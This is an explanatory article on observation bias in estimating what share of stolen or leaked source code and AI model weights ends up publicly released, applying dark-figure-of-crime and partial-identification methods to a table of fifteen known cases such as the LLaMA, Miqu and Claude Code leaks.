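# Observation bias and the unknown denominator in counting software and model leaks

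## What is being counted, and why the total is unknown

Observation bias is the distortion that arises when some outcomes are more likely than others to be recorded. It affects any attempt to count how often stolen software, or a stolen AI model, ends up on the open internet. If a thief posts a file publicly, strangers find it, journalists write about it, and the owner usually learns of it soon. But if an intelligence service or a rival firm keeps the copy for itself, the owner and the public may never find out. A tally of known cases will therefore include nearly all of the public postings but only an unknown share of the thefts kept secret.

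### What a thief takes

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers translate into a working program. Anyone who has it can see how the program works, change it and build their own version. AI models like those behind today's chatbots consist mostly of model weights, which are numbers learned during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

Weights are worth stealing because someone who has them can skip training the model, according to the research organisation RAND (2024). Training a leading model takes vast amounts of data and computing power, and RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights still needs computers to run the model, which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also need the model's architecture,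 the structure the weights fit into, but they might be able to infer it from the weights.

When someone steals code, nothing goes missing, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays where it was. On his last afternoon as a programmer at Goldman Sachs, in June 2009, Sergey Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code from the bank's high-frequency trading system and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then deleted the encryption program and his command history, went home and downloaded the code to his own computer. A jury convicted him, in part under a federal law against moving stolen goods across state lines. The Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), reasoning on the stolen-goods charge that he had taken nothing physical and had not deprived Goldman of the use of its code. New York's highest court, applying a different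 statute, later upheld a state conviction for the same copying, on the ground that a person can mean to appropriate code without meaning to deprive the owner of it (New York Appellate Digest, 2018). Goldman still had its code after the upload, which is what matters for counting.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner has no loss to notice. The owner has to learn of the leak some other way, such as from an odd transfer in a log, a tip-off, or a copy that turns up where it shouldn't. Large transfers may be easier to spot or block. RAND assumed that the weights of leading models run to terabytes, while half a million lines of source code come to perhaps 20 or 30 megabytes. This difference is one reason to be cautious about applying figures for software leaks to AI models.

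### Four events that go by one name

The words "breach", "theft" and "leak" cover four separate events. Unauthorised access means getting into a system or file without permission. Copying means making a copy without the right to do so. Private use means that the thief or those the thief serves keep the copy to themselves, whether or not they ever run it, which an outsider could rarely tell. Public release means making the copy available to anyone who looks for it.

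An invented example shows how unauthorised access, copying, private use and public release differ. A company keeps a weather-forecasting model in a single file, and an intruder logs in to its network with an engineer's stolen password. If she sees the file and leaves, there has been only unauthorised access. If she downloads the file and her disk fails the same night, she has copied it, but no one has used it or passed it on. She might instead give her copy to a rival forecaster, which runs the model for three years and tells no one. In the fourth year, an unhappy employee of the rival puts the file on a download site, where anyone can get it. The company's own copy has remained untouched throughout, and the company may well learn of the intrusion only from the download site.

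Real cases can skip stages. Aleynikov's copying was unauthorised, but he had permission to use Goldman's computers, so the trial court dismissed the computer-intrusion charge. A thief who posts a file immediately skips the private-use stage.

An incident counts as a theft of code or weights only if someone copied them. If an intruder reached the code or the weights but copied neither, the incident is a breach.

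### The release ratio

The release ratio is the share of all thefts and leaks that end in public release:

release ratio = thefts and leaks that ended in public release ÷ all thefts and leaks, known and unknown

The numerator of this fraction, the number of thefts that ended in public release, is fairly easy to count because a public release is hard to miss. The denominator is unknown because it also includes hidden cases, the thefts that are not publicly known. Suppose researchers know of ten thefts, six of which ended in public release, and so report a ratio of 60%. If there were also 20 hidden cases, all in private use, the true figure would be 6 out of 30, or 20%. With 90 such cases, it would be 6%. Studying the ten known thefts more carefully would not show which figure is right.

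People want the ratio because they disagree about whether AI companies should publish their models' weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, argued that closing models would not keep them from China. He wrote that adversaries of the United States were "great at espionage" and that closed models would leave the best AI with those adversaries and a few large companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI*.

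Zuckerberg's argument assumes a low release ratio, because spies would have the models and ordinary people wouldn't only if most stolen copies stayed in private use. If thieves usually posted what they stole, the general public would get closed models too, only later. Someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals or terrorists could accept the same assumption and draw the opposite conclusion, that closed weights would still keep a dangerous model from most people who might misuse it, even if a foreign state had a copy.

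Publishing a model is certain to spread it. Theft spreads it only if the stolen copy then gets out, so the chance of spread through theft is the probability of theft multiplied by the release ratio. With a 40% chance of theft (an invented figure), a release ratio of 60% gives a 24% chance that the model spreads to everyone, while a ratio of 5% gives 2%. A tenfold error in the ratio would therefore cause a tenfold error in the result. This calculation assumes a single theft, and that thieves would treat a dangerous model as they treated what they stole before, which they might not.

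The dispute continues. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta still launched new open-weight models in August 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported Zuckerberg's complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign labs.

### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists have worked on a similar problem for almost two centuries. They use the term "dark figure" for the number of crimes that never reach the official record. Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026), in *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, trace the idea to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet in 1832 and explain that a crime is recorded only if somebody commits it and somebody brings it to light. A rise in recorded crime could therefore come from more crimes being committed or from more being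 brought to light.

Quetelet proposed assuming that the ratio of known to unknown offences hardly varies. As the encyclopedia entry *Statistics* explains, the recorded cases are then representative of the whole, and the dark figure matters little. Comparing kinds of crime requires the stronger assumption that every kind has about the same chance of becoming known.

American data on theft show how badly that can fail. Each year the US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys a large sample of households about the crimes they have suffered and whether the police heard of them. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, give these results for 2024 (the estimates include attempts):

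| | Estimated total | Share reported to police | Implied number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,120 | 75.0% | about 631,000 |
| Other theft | 10,618,790 | 25.4% | about 2,697,000 |

Vehicle thefts made up about 7% of the combined total but about 19% of the thefts reported to the police. A researcher who used only police reports would overestimate the share of vehicle thefts by a factor of more than two and a half, even if every report were accurate. Collecting more of these reports would not correct the error. Counting stolen software poses the same problem, with public release corresponding to vehicle theft and private use to other theft.

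Criminologists at least have the survey, which gives them an estimate of the denominator, but that estimate depends on how the interviewers ask. In 2024 the Bureau used its old questionnaire for half of the sample and a redesigned one for the other half. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 13.1 million property crimes for that year from the old version and 18.4 million from the new one. The new total includes about 1.4 million acts of vandalism, which the old version left out. That explains only part of the gap, because the estimate for vehicle theft alone was 841,120 with the old version and 1,190,520 with the new one. The Bureau warns against comparing the two series.

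Stolen code is harder to count, because a survey of victims can include only the thefts they know about. An owner who notices a theft may also keep quiet about it, so visibility, the probability that a theft becomes publicly known, depends on disclosure as well as detection.

Bellert and colleagues estimated the dark figure for cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons, St Gallen and Zug. Police data showed monthly rates of 0.03% in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug, while their statistical model put the true rates at 9.8% to 17.9% and 2.4% to 10.8%, which would mean that over 99% of cases are missing from the police data. The paper is a preliminary version, its estimates rest on assumptions about which factors affect crime without affecting detection, and it covers cybercrime in general, so the 99% can't be applied to thefts of source code, let alone weights. Still, the paper makes it a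 serious possibility that the hidden total is many times larger than the known one. Bellert and colleagues also repeat a 1967 warning from Biderman and Reiss that when a new method uncovers part of the dark figure, it is more important to ask which cases the method favours than how many it has found.

### Hard cases, and a rule for each

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a top model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. With so few known cases, how one or two are classified can change the ratio considerably, so the classification rules need to be set before the counting starts.

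A deliberate release by the owner is not a theft or a leak, so the release and any copies people make afterwards are left out of both the numerator and the denominator. RAND makes the related point that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A theft that took place before the official release still counts. When a theft or leak includes both secret and public material, only the secret part counts. Aleynikov's upload, for example, contained some open-source software along with Goldman's own code.

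Accidental publication is harder to classify. A company might leave its source code in a package it ships to customers, or on a server that anyone can reach. Nobody stole the code, but the effect can be the same as if a thief had released it. The rule is to count it as a leak once at least one outsider has copied the file, and as a public release if the file became available to anyone who looked for it. Accidents need a separate column so that readers can include them in the ratio when studying how far secrets spread, and exclude them when studying what thieves do with stolen files.

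Employees, contractors, customers and outside researchers often hold copies legitimately. A leak by one of these authorised recipients begins when they make or pass on a copy beyond what the owner allowed. Like any other theft or leak, it counts as public release if the recipient posts the file and as private use if the file goes to a new employer or a foreign government. It counts whether or not the recipient meant harm.

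Sellers on closed forums also offer stolen code to members or to a single buyer. These sales count as private use as long as a would-be user has to gain admission or pay. This holds however many people have seen the advertisement, because it reveals the theft without making the file available to everyone. If a buyer later posts the file openly, the case becomes a public release.

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) copies abilities without taking the weights, so it is not counted in the ratio. If investigators can prove copying but lose track of the copy, the case belongs in the denominator, with its outcome marked as unknown.

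All of these labels are provisional, but they can only change to a later stage. Each case is labeled by the furthest stage it is known to have reached on the day of the count, and a copy that has been in private use for years can still become public. The case then counts as a public release permanently, because no one can recall a file from everyone who has downloaded it.

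## How unequal visibility skews the ratio

A release ratio computed from known cases will usually be too high. The size of the error depends on how visible two kinds of theft are. Let U stand for the number of thefts and leaks that ended in public release, and V for the number in which the copy stayed private. A case of public release becomes publicly known with probability p, and a case in which the copy stayed private becomes known with probability q. On average, the record then holds pU public cases and qV private ones:

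true ratio = U ÷ (U + V)

observed ratio = pU ÷ (pU + qV)

The effect of p and q is easier to see in odds, the number of public cases for every private one. The true odds are U ÷ V and the observed odds are pU ÷ qV, so

observed odds = true odds × (p ÷ q)

Low visibility alone does not bias the ratio. If p and q were both 2%, researchers would hear of very few thefts, but the ratio among those few would be right on average. But if public releases are ten times as visible as private thefts, the observed odds are ten times too high.

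Suppose, in an invented example, that researchers know of 12 thefts that ended in public release and 8 in which the copy stayed private. The observed ratio is 60%. Suppose also that p is 0.95. Dividing each known count by its visibility gives an estimate of the total, so there were about 12.6 public releases (12 ÷ 0.95). If q is 0.5, there were 16 private thefts (8 ÷ 0.5), and the true ratio is 12.6 out of 28.6, or about 44%. Lower values of q change the picture much more:

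| q | Estimated private thefts | Hidden private thefts | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 72 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 400 | 392 | 3% |

Every row has the same 20 known cases. An error in p matters far less than an error in q. With q at 0.1, lowering p from 0.95 to 0.8 raises the true ratio only from 14% to 16%.

### The steps that make up q

A private theft becomes publicly known only if somebody notices the intrusion or the copying, somebody then recognises that the thief took this particular asset (the source code or the weights), and somebody who knows this discloses it. The probability q is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each measured among the thefts that got that far. With invented values of 40% for noticing, 50% for recognising and 25% for disclosing, q is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.05. None of these values looks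 extreme, yet 19 out of 20 private thefts would stay hidden, and the true ratio in the example would be 7%.

Criminologists break down police statistics in a similar way. *The Darkfield of Cybercrime* (Kleinewiese, 2022) describes them as the joint result of the crimes themselves, victims' reporting, and how the police investigate, classify and record cases. Stolen code must also be noticed and recognised before the victim can report it.

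In 2006, intruders broke into the servers of the security company Symantec and copied source code for several products, including versions of Norton Antivirus and the remote-access program pcAnywhere. According to International Business Times' *Hacked Symantec Security Software Goes Rogue*, Symantec knew of the breach but not of the theft. In January 2012, a hacker calling himself Yama Tough, from a group named the Lords of Dharmaraja, announced that he had the code. Symantec first said that the group might have code for two older products, taken from a third party's systems. On 17 January, the company admitted that the code came from its own servers (Rashid, 2012, *Symantec Confirms Source Code Stolen in 2006 Breach It Didn’t Know About*). Its statement in SecurityWeek's *Symantec Says Norton Source Code Was Stolen in 2006 Attack* shows that the list of affected products had also grown.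 Melih Abdulhayoglu, the head of another security firm, Comodo, asked how Symantec could be sure that nothing else had been taken. A company can recognise the theft of one asset and still miss another that the same intruder took.

Some figures exist for disclosure, but none are specific to source code. Bellert and colleagues cite a 2023 Keeper Security survey in which 48% of participants said nobody had reported incidents to the authorities, and 41% said nobody had reported them even internally. They also cite a 2015 US Department of Justice estimate that victims report only 15% of cyber incidents. Reporting an incident to the authorities does not make it public, so the publicly known share could be even lower.

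Because the probabilities multiply, a change in disclosure alone can shift the observed ratio. Suppose a new law raised the chance of disclosure in the example from 25% to 75%. Then q would rise from 0.05 to 0.15, and researchers could expect to know of 24 private thefts instead of 8. The observed ratio would fall from 60% to 33% even if thieves behaved as before.

Some thefts become public even though the victim never discloses them, for instance when a defector talks. If this gave every private theft an independent 3% chance of exposure, q would rise from 5% to about 8% (1 − 0.95 × 0.97), and the true ratio would be 11% instead of 7%. Even an unlikely route to exposure changes the ratio noticeably when q is this small.

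### What the known cases show without q

Researchers can put an upper limit on the ratio without knowing q. If they see every public release, so that p is 1, there were exactly 12 public releases and at least the 8 private thefts they know of. The ratio then can't be more than 12 out of 20, or 60%. If p is 0.95, the limit rises only to about 61%. But researchers can't set a useful lower limit, because they could know of the same 8 private thefts whether there were 8 in total or 8,000. With 8,000, the ratio would be about 0.15%.

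Economists call this situation partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a range narrower than the logically possible one but wider than a single value (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). Identification is therefore a matter of degree, as Molinari (2020) also points out in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. In the example, the logical range is 0 to 100%, and the assumption that researchers see every public release narrows it to 0 to 60%.

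Manski distinguishes identification problems from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Someone who knew that q was exactly 0.02 would still have an imprecise estimate, because 8 known private thefts might be unusually many or few. A 95% interval would run from roughly 170 to 790 private thefts, which puts the ratio between about 2% and 7%. More cases would narrow that interval, but they would not help someone who doesn't know q, because a list a hundred times as long, compiled with the same visibilities, would still show a ratio of about 60%. That person needs better data on q or on the thefts that existing sources miss.

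Researchers faced much the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when deaths were easier to see than mild infections. In March 2020, the World Health Organization announced that about 3.4% of people with reported cases had died. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, pointed out that this kind of rate is an upper limit on the true fatality rate if deaths are recorded accurately. For Italy on 6 April, the rate among people with confirmed infections was 12.5%, and they put the true rate between 0.1% and 8.6%.

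Their upper limit was below 12.5% because they assumed that at least a tenth of the people who tested negative were infected, which enlarged the denominator. For the lower limit, they needed a maximum number of infections among the nearly 99% of Italians who were untested. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since a test usually required symptoms or close contact with a known case.

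A parallel assumption for stolen code would be that companies whose networks nobody has examined are no more likely to have lost code than companies that called in investigators. That seems reasonable, but it sets an upper limit on the overall rate of theft only if investigators can tell which of the examined companies lost code, and a careful thief may leave too little evidence for that.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range but are harder to believe, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Partial Identification of the Dark Figure of Crime* (Fé, 2024) shows this trade-off using the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Depending on the assumptions, the range for the dark figure is as wide as 0–77% or as narrow as 35–41%. Fé considers 31–51% credible. That range allows for 25% reporting error but assumes that no survey respondent claims to be the victim of a crime that didn't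 happen.

### Known thefts with unknown outcomes

Sometimes investigators can prove that a thief copied a file but can't determine what happened to the copy. Suppose researchers know of five such thefts in addition to the 20 in the example. If none of the five ended in public release, the ratio among known thefts is 12 out of 25, or 48%. If all five did, it is 17 out of 25, or 68%. These are worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the missing outcomes. The gap between them always equals the share of cases whose outcome is missing, which here is five out of 25, or 20 percentage points.

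Dropping the five cases and reporting 60% assumes that their outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that the cases with missing outcomes resemble the others. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside a well-run experiment. It is especially doubtful for stolen files, because a public release is the outcome that investigators are most likely to find. If the five thefts were no more likely than the others to have ended in public release, the ratio among known thefts is between 48% and 60%. If researchers see every public release, none of the five ended that way, and the ratio is 48%. The upper limit for all thefts, known and hidden, then also falls from 60% to 48%.

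Worst-case bounds work less well for hidden thefts because nobody knows how many there are, whereas a pollster knows how many people didn't answer. Without that number, nobody can calculate how far apart the bounds should be. The upper bound also depends on the assumption that public releases are visible. If there were 75 hidden thefts on top of the 25 known ones, and public releases could go unnoticed, all 75 might have ended up on obscure download sites, and the ratio could be as high as 92%.

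### Estimating crime and reporting together

Some economists try to estimate unreported crime directly. To separate the chance of crime from the chance of reporting, Bellert and colleagues look for factors that should affect only one of them. They assume, for instance, that being an online shop affects a company's exposure to crime but not its willingness to report. They also assume that legal form affects reporting but not exposure, because limited companies have stricter disclosure duties. Limited companies make up 34% of the companies registered in St Gallen but account for 77% of the reported incidents, and the model treats the effect of legal form as a difference in reporting.

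On simulated data for a million potential victims, the method estimated a crime rate of 72.7%, close to the true rate of 72.1%. Its results for the Swiss data are less stable. Adding company size to the set of factors cut the estimated monthly rate from 17.9% to 10.8% for St Gallen and from 9.8% to 2.4% for Zug. (The paper's introduction groups these four figures by model, though its wording suggests ranges for each canton.) Bellert and colleagues also tested whether each set of factors really affected only crime or only reporting. The test statistics were between 31 and 145, far above the critical value of 6.63, so the researchers advise caution.

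Stolen code would be harder to study this way. The Swiss data covered 1,645 reported incidents and included a register of the companies in both cantons. Known thefts of model weights are far too few for such a statistical model, and a release ratio would need separate estimates of how visible public and private cases are. The method also assumes that every recorded incident really happened.

### False claims

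That assumption often fails for extortion records. Gangs name their victims on websites and threaten to publish stolen files, but some of the victims are made up. In January 2026, a new gang called 0APT listed more than 190 victims within a week. Researchers at the security company Cyderes, quoted by Computer Weekly, doubted the list because established gangs usually space out their announcements and offer proof. A rival gang, KryBit, later hacked 0APT and leaked its internal files. *Infighting in the Ransomware Scene* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team ThaiCERT, reports that the security company Halcyon concluded from those files that 0APT had invented every victim.

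Some claims of stolen source code are false. In 2024, a group called Mogilevich claimed to have taken 189 gigabytes of data, including source code, from the game developer Epic Games. Epic said there was "zero evidence" of this, according to PC Gamer's *Group that claimed it stole data from Epic admits it didn't happen*. The link Mogilevich later posted to the supposed data led to a confession that the group was a scam, according to Cyber Daily's *Epic Games ‘hacker’ Mogilevich admits it was a scam operation* (2024).

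A false claim recorded as a public release raises the observed ratio. If 3 of the 12 public cases in the example never happened, the ratio should have been 9 out of 17, or 53%, and 60% is still a valid upper limit, though a looser one. But a false claim can also be recorded as a private case. Mogilevich, for example, was offering its supposed data for sale, and a sale to one buyer counts as private use. If 3 of the 8 private cases were false instead, the ratio should have been 12 out of 17, or 71%, and the 60% limit would be wrong. A list therefore needs proof of private thefts as much as of public releases, such as a sample of the code that the owner confirms is real.

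### Copies published years later

Some thefts that count as private today will end in public release. A list drawn up in 2011 would have left out the Symantec theft. On 18 January 2012 Rashid wrote that the code hadn't appeared online, so a list from that day would have counted it as a private case. Yama Tough tried to extort US$50,000 from Symantec by threatening to release the code. By mid-March the company had confirmed that the Norton Antivirus code was out (Raywood, 2012, *Symantec confirms Norton AV code leaked*), which made the case a public release about six years after the theft.

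Statisticians call this problem censoring: observation stops before an event has had time to happen. Suppose 5% of the copies still in private hands become public each year (another invented figure). About 10% of stolen copies would be public after two years and 40% after ten. A list of mostly recent thefts would therefore show a lower ratio than a list of older ones, even if the thieves behaved identically. To compare the two lists fairly, a researcher could count only releases within five years of the theft and leave out any theft less than five years old.

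Public releases are permanent, so the number of thefts from a given year that have led to a release can only grow. Manski and Molinari use the same reasoning for infections, since anyone infected by one date has also been infected by every later date. A lower limit for today therefore also holds in the future, but an upper limit may not. The 60% limit applies only to the day of the count, and the share that eventually becomes public could be higher.

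Unequal visibility usually raises the observed ratio, while censoring lowers it. Late publication can be the reason a theft is known. Symantec recognised the theft only after Yama Tough went public, and the case might still be unknown if he had kept quiet. This is one reason to expect p to be much higher than q.

### Differences between thieves and decades

A single value of q can hide large differences between thieves. Suppose that employees moving to new jobs committed 20 private thefts, of which 30% became known, and intelligence services committed 200, of which 1% became known. The record would contain 6 thefts by employees and 2 by intelligence services, so the average q is 8 out of 220, or 3.6%. But a researcher would learn about visibility mainly from the employees' cases and might put q at 30%, which gives an estimate of 27 private thefts instead of 220. With the 12 known public releases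 from the earlier example, the release ratio would then be 32% instead of 5%.

Visibility can also change over time. Suppose each of two decades had 10 public releases and 100 private thefts, with p at 0.95 throughout. If better company logs raised q from 0.02 in the first decade to 0.1 in the second, the expected number of known private thefts would rise from 2 to 10, and the observed ratio would fall from 83% to 49%. Someone comparing the two decades might wrongly conclude that thieves had become less willing to publish what they stole.

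### When the bias runs the other way

If private thefts are more visible than public releases, the observed ratio is too low. This could happen if many public releases were obscure accidents that nobody reported to the company. A company that suspects a former employee of taking code to a rival has a reason to sue, and the lawsuit puts a private theft on the public record. If p were 0.2 and q were 0.4, the 12 public and 8 private cases in the example would represent 60 public releases and 20 private thefts, so the true ratio would be 75% and 60% would no longer be an upper limit.

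The choice of source can also reverse the bias, because each source has its own p and q. Prosecutors can charge an employee who took code to a rival more easily than a stranger who posted it anonymously. A list based only on prosecutions could therefore miss many public releases and make the ratio too low, while a list based on news reports would probably make it too high.

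## What lists of known cases show

The table below lists 15 cases in which someone took or leaked a company's private software or AI model. The list is incomplete and skewed towards companies that journalists follow and towards the years since 2022. "None known" means only that no openly available copy has come to light.

| Taken or leaked | Asset | How the case became known | Public copy? | Delay before release |
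|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Symantec security software code | Hacker's announcement in 2012 | Yes | About 6 years |
| June 2009 | Goldman Sachs trading code | Prosecution | None known | – |
| 2020–21 | Parts of Microsoft's Azure, Intune and Exchange code | Company statement | None known | – |
| February 2022 | Nvidia graphics software code | Thieves' posts, then company statement | Yes | Days |
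| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion weights | Copy on 4chan | Yes | Unknown |
| October 2022 | NovelAI weights and code | Copy online | Yes | Days |
| 2022–23 | Google files on AI chips and software | Indictment of Linwei Ding | None known | – |
| December 2022 | Okta login software code | Company statement | None known | – |
| December 2022 | Code from GitHub's older projects | Company statement | None known | – |
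| December 2022 | Slack private code | Company statement | None known | – |
| February–March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA weights | Link on 4chan | Yes | Days |
| By January 2024 | Mistral weights ("Miqu") | Copy on Hugging Face | Yes | Unknown, at most about 4 months |
| By August 2025 | F5 network software code | Company statement | None known | – |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Code source | Copy in a published package | Yes | None (accident) |
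| May 2026 | GitHub internal code | Thieves' claim, then company statement | None known, offered for sale | – |

Seven of the 15 cases ended in public release, so the observed release ratio is 47%. That figure depends on some debatable choices, such as including the Google case, because Ding's indictment concerns confidential files about chips and software rather than a body of source code. Without that case, the ratio is 7 out of 14, or 50%.

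Some incidents are missing because nobody had shown that code or weights were copied. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a staff member at Elon Musk's company xAI had exposed a key to private models that were apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Such a key lets an outsider query a model, which is not the same as taking its weights. In September 2022 a hacker posted early footage of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI and threatened to release source code. Risky Biz News (2022) reported that Rockstar, the developer, had confirmed the footage but had not said whether the hacker had the code.

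A third omission could matter more. *GitHub issues final report on supply-chain source code intrusions* (Ducklin, 2022) describes how intruders got into the private source code of various customers of GitHub, a code-hosting site. GitHub notified the victims individually, so the public learned of one event, not each customer's loss. If 20 of those customers (an invented number) had code stolen and none of it was posted, the ratio would drop from 47% to 20%.

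Three of the eight cases with no known public copy are hard to classify. According to Tech Newsday's *Okta reports stolen source code*, Okta said that someone had copied its source code. Slack disclosed a similar intrusion soon afterwards, and Risky Biz News (2023) complained that both companies had given too little detail to tell whether the two were related. Also in December, an intruder used an access token to clone GitHub's own repositories (project folders), which Ducklin says the company noticed the next day. What happened to the copied code is unknown in all three cases, so the ratio lies between 47% and 67%. Code from companies this prominent would probably have attracted attention if someone had posted it, so the calculations below treat the three as private.

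### Four leaks of model weights

All four cases involving weights ended in public release, and the anonymous message board 4chan played a part in each of them.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, reportedly appeared on 4chan before its official release in August 2022. Stability AI had already given copies to researchers and was about to publish the model. The leak still counts under the rules set out earlier because it preceded the release.

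NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures, was hacked in early October 2022. Within days, people could download its image models and some of its source code for free. Its owner, Anlatan, spent weeks trying to remove copies. In a takedown notice of 30 November, published by GitHub (2022), the company complained about a repository that contained some of its server code and linked to downloads of the leaked software. The notice also listed 23 forks, which are copies of the repository that other users made under their own accounts. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code.

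NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model itself, for research and personal use. Someone checking today whether the file is public would find a legitimate download and might never learn that there had been a theft.

LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023, leaked without a break-in. Meta let approved researchers download the weights, and on Friday 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add it to its project page. The largest of the four models had 65 billion parameters (the learned numbers), and CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. Fortune (2023) repeated Vice's description of the leak as the first of its kind from a major technology company.

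Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its approach. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Mark Zuckerberg in a letter that Meta should have known the model would spread, and asked how many researchers the company had approved (US Senate, 2023).

The Mistral case began with a file that nobody could identify. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried it found that it came close to GPT-4 on one test. VentureBeat reported their guesses about its origin, which included a deliberate leak by the French company Mistral and a new model whose name stood for "Mistral quantized". (Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.)

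Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. He said Mistral had finished the leaked model's main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. The employee could therefore have held the weights for four months at most.

Miqu suggests that a public leak can go unrecognized. Anyone could download the file, but only Mensch's confirmation established that it was a leak. If he had kept quiet, a careful researcher might have recorded only an unusually good model from an anonymous user. In the formula, p (the chance that a public release becomes known) is below 1 even when thousands of people have the file.

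### Extortion, accident and sale

Extortion groups publish code to pressure its owner. In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into the chip company Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards and make its drivers open source. Within days the group posted an archive including source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving game graphics. Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken proprietary information and begun to leak it.

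Lapsus$ later posted source code from Samsung and Microsoft in March. Adding those two cases to the table would raise the ratio to 9 out of 17, or 53%, so one active group can noticeably change the ratio in a list this short.

In March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, but not the weights of the model behind it. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* puts the leak at 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines, which users quickly copied to GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging a release and said there had been no security breach, according to TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'*. The company sent takedown notices, but copies kept spreading across thousands of GitHub pages.

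Two months later, GitHub suffered a much larger loss, this time through theft. The company detected the intrusion on 18 May 2026 and traced it to a malicious code editor add-on on an employee's computer. In its *Investigation update* (2026), GitHub called the thieves' claim of about 3,800 repositories "directionally consistent" with its own findings. On 29 May the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security confirmed in *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) that the repositories contained proprietary source code. The group responsible, TeamPCP, was looking for buyers, and Secure Blink (2026) writes that the group's claims were circulating before GitHub confirmed the investigation. GitHub might have disclosed the theft without those claims. But thieves who want to sell code, unlike spies, have to tell somebody about it, so known private thefts probably overrepresent sellers.

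### The ratio under other rules

The table's 47% includes an accident and several leaks by people who had received the files legitimately. The next table shows the ratio under narrower rules, followed by the results of the formula from the previous section with p at 0.95 and three values of q, the chance that a private theft becomes known.

| Rule | Public releases out of known cases | Observed ratio | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.02 |
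|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 7 of 15 | 47% | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| Without accidental publication | 6 of 14 | 43% | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| Break-ins by outsiders only | 3 of 9 | 33% | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| Weights only | 4 of 4 | 100% | No useful estimate | No useful estimate | No useful estimate |

The third row drops the accident, the leaks by authorised recipients and the two employee cases (Goldman Sachs and Google). Across the first three rows, the choice of rule changes the observed ratio by at most 14 percentage points. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.02 divides each estimate by more than 15. Whether Claude Code belongs on the list therefore matters far less than the value of q.

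For weights, there are no known private thefts to scale up, so the formula would give a release ratio of 100% even if private thefts almost never became known. If there had been 30 private thefts of weights, each with a 2% chance of becoming known, the probability that none had become known would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The true ratio would then be about 12%, but the most likely list would still show four public releases and no private thefts.

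### How cases get onto lists

Most of the public cases became known because the leaked material was published. Of the eight private cases in the table, five are known only from company statements, two came from prosecutors, and one came to light when thieves advertised their goods. If the five companies had said nothing, public releases would have made up 7 of the 10 listed cases, or 70%, even though the thieves' actions would have been the same.

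Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources worldwide. The AI Incident Database files events under the harm that an AI system allegedly caused. Its entry on the Stable Diffusion leak, *Incident 314*, is titled after the fake celebrity pornography that 4chan users made with the model, and mentions the leak only in the description. A researcher who searched the titles for stolen models would miss it. If the same weights had gone secretly to a rival company, there would have been no pornography to report and probably no entry.

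These databases can still record a taking without a public release. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code* (2026) combines the Claude Code leak with Anthropic's unrelated accusation that Chinese firms had extracted Claude's capabilities through networks of accounts. The alleged extraction had not led to any stolen file appearing in public, and the monitor picked it up because Anthropic complained. But the accusation describes distillation, which the release ratio leaves out. The monitor's explanation for counting the item as an incident or hazard cites concerns about military use of Claude. Someone counting thefts would have to split the entry, reclassify one half and check the original reports.

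So the entry describes something close to a private theft of a model, but not an actual one. A database that relies on news could include a real case only if a victim, a prosecutor or a defector made it public.

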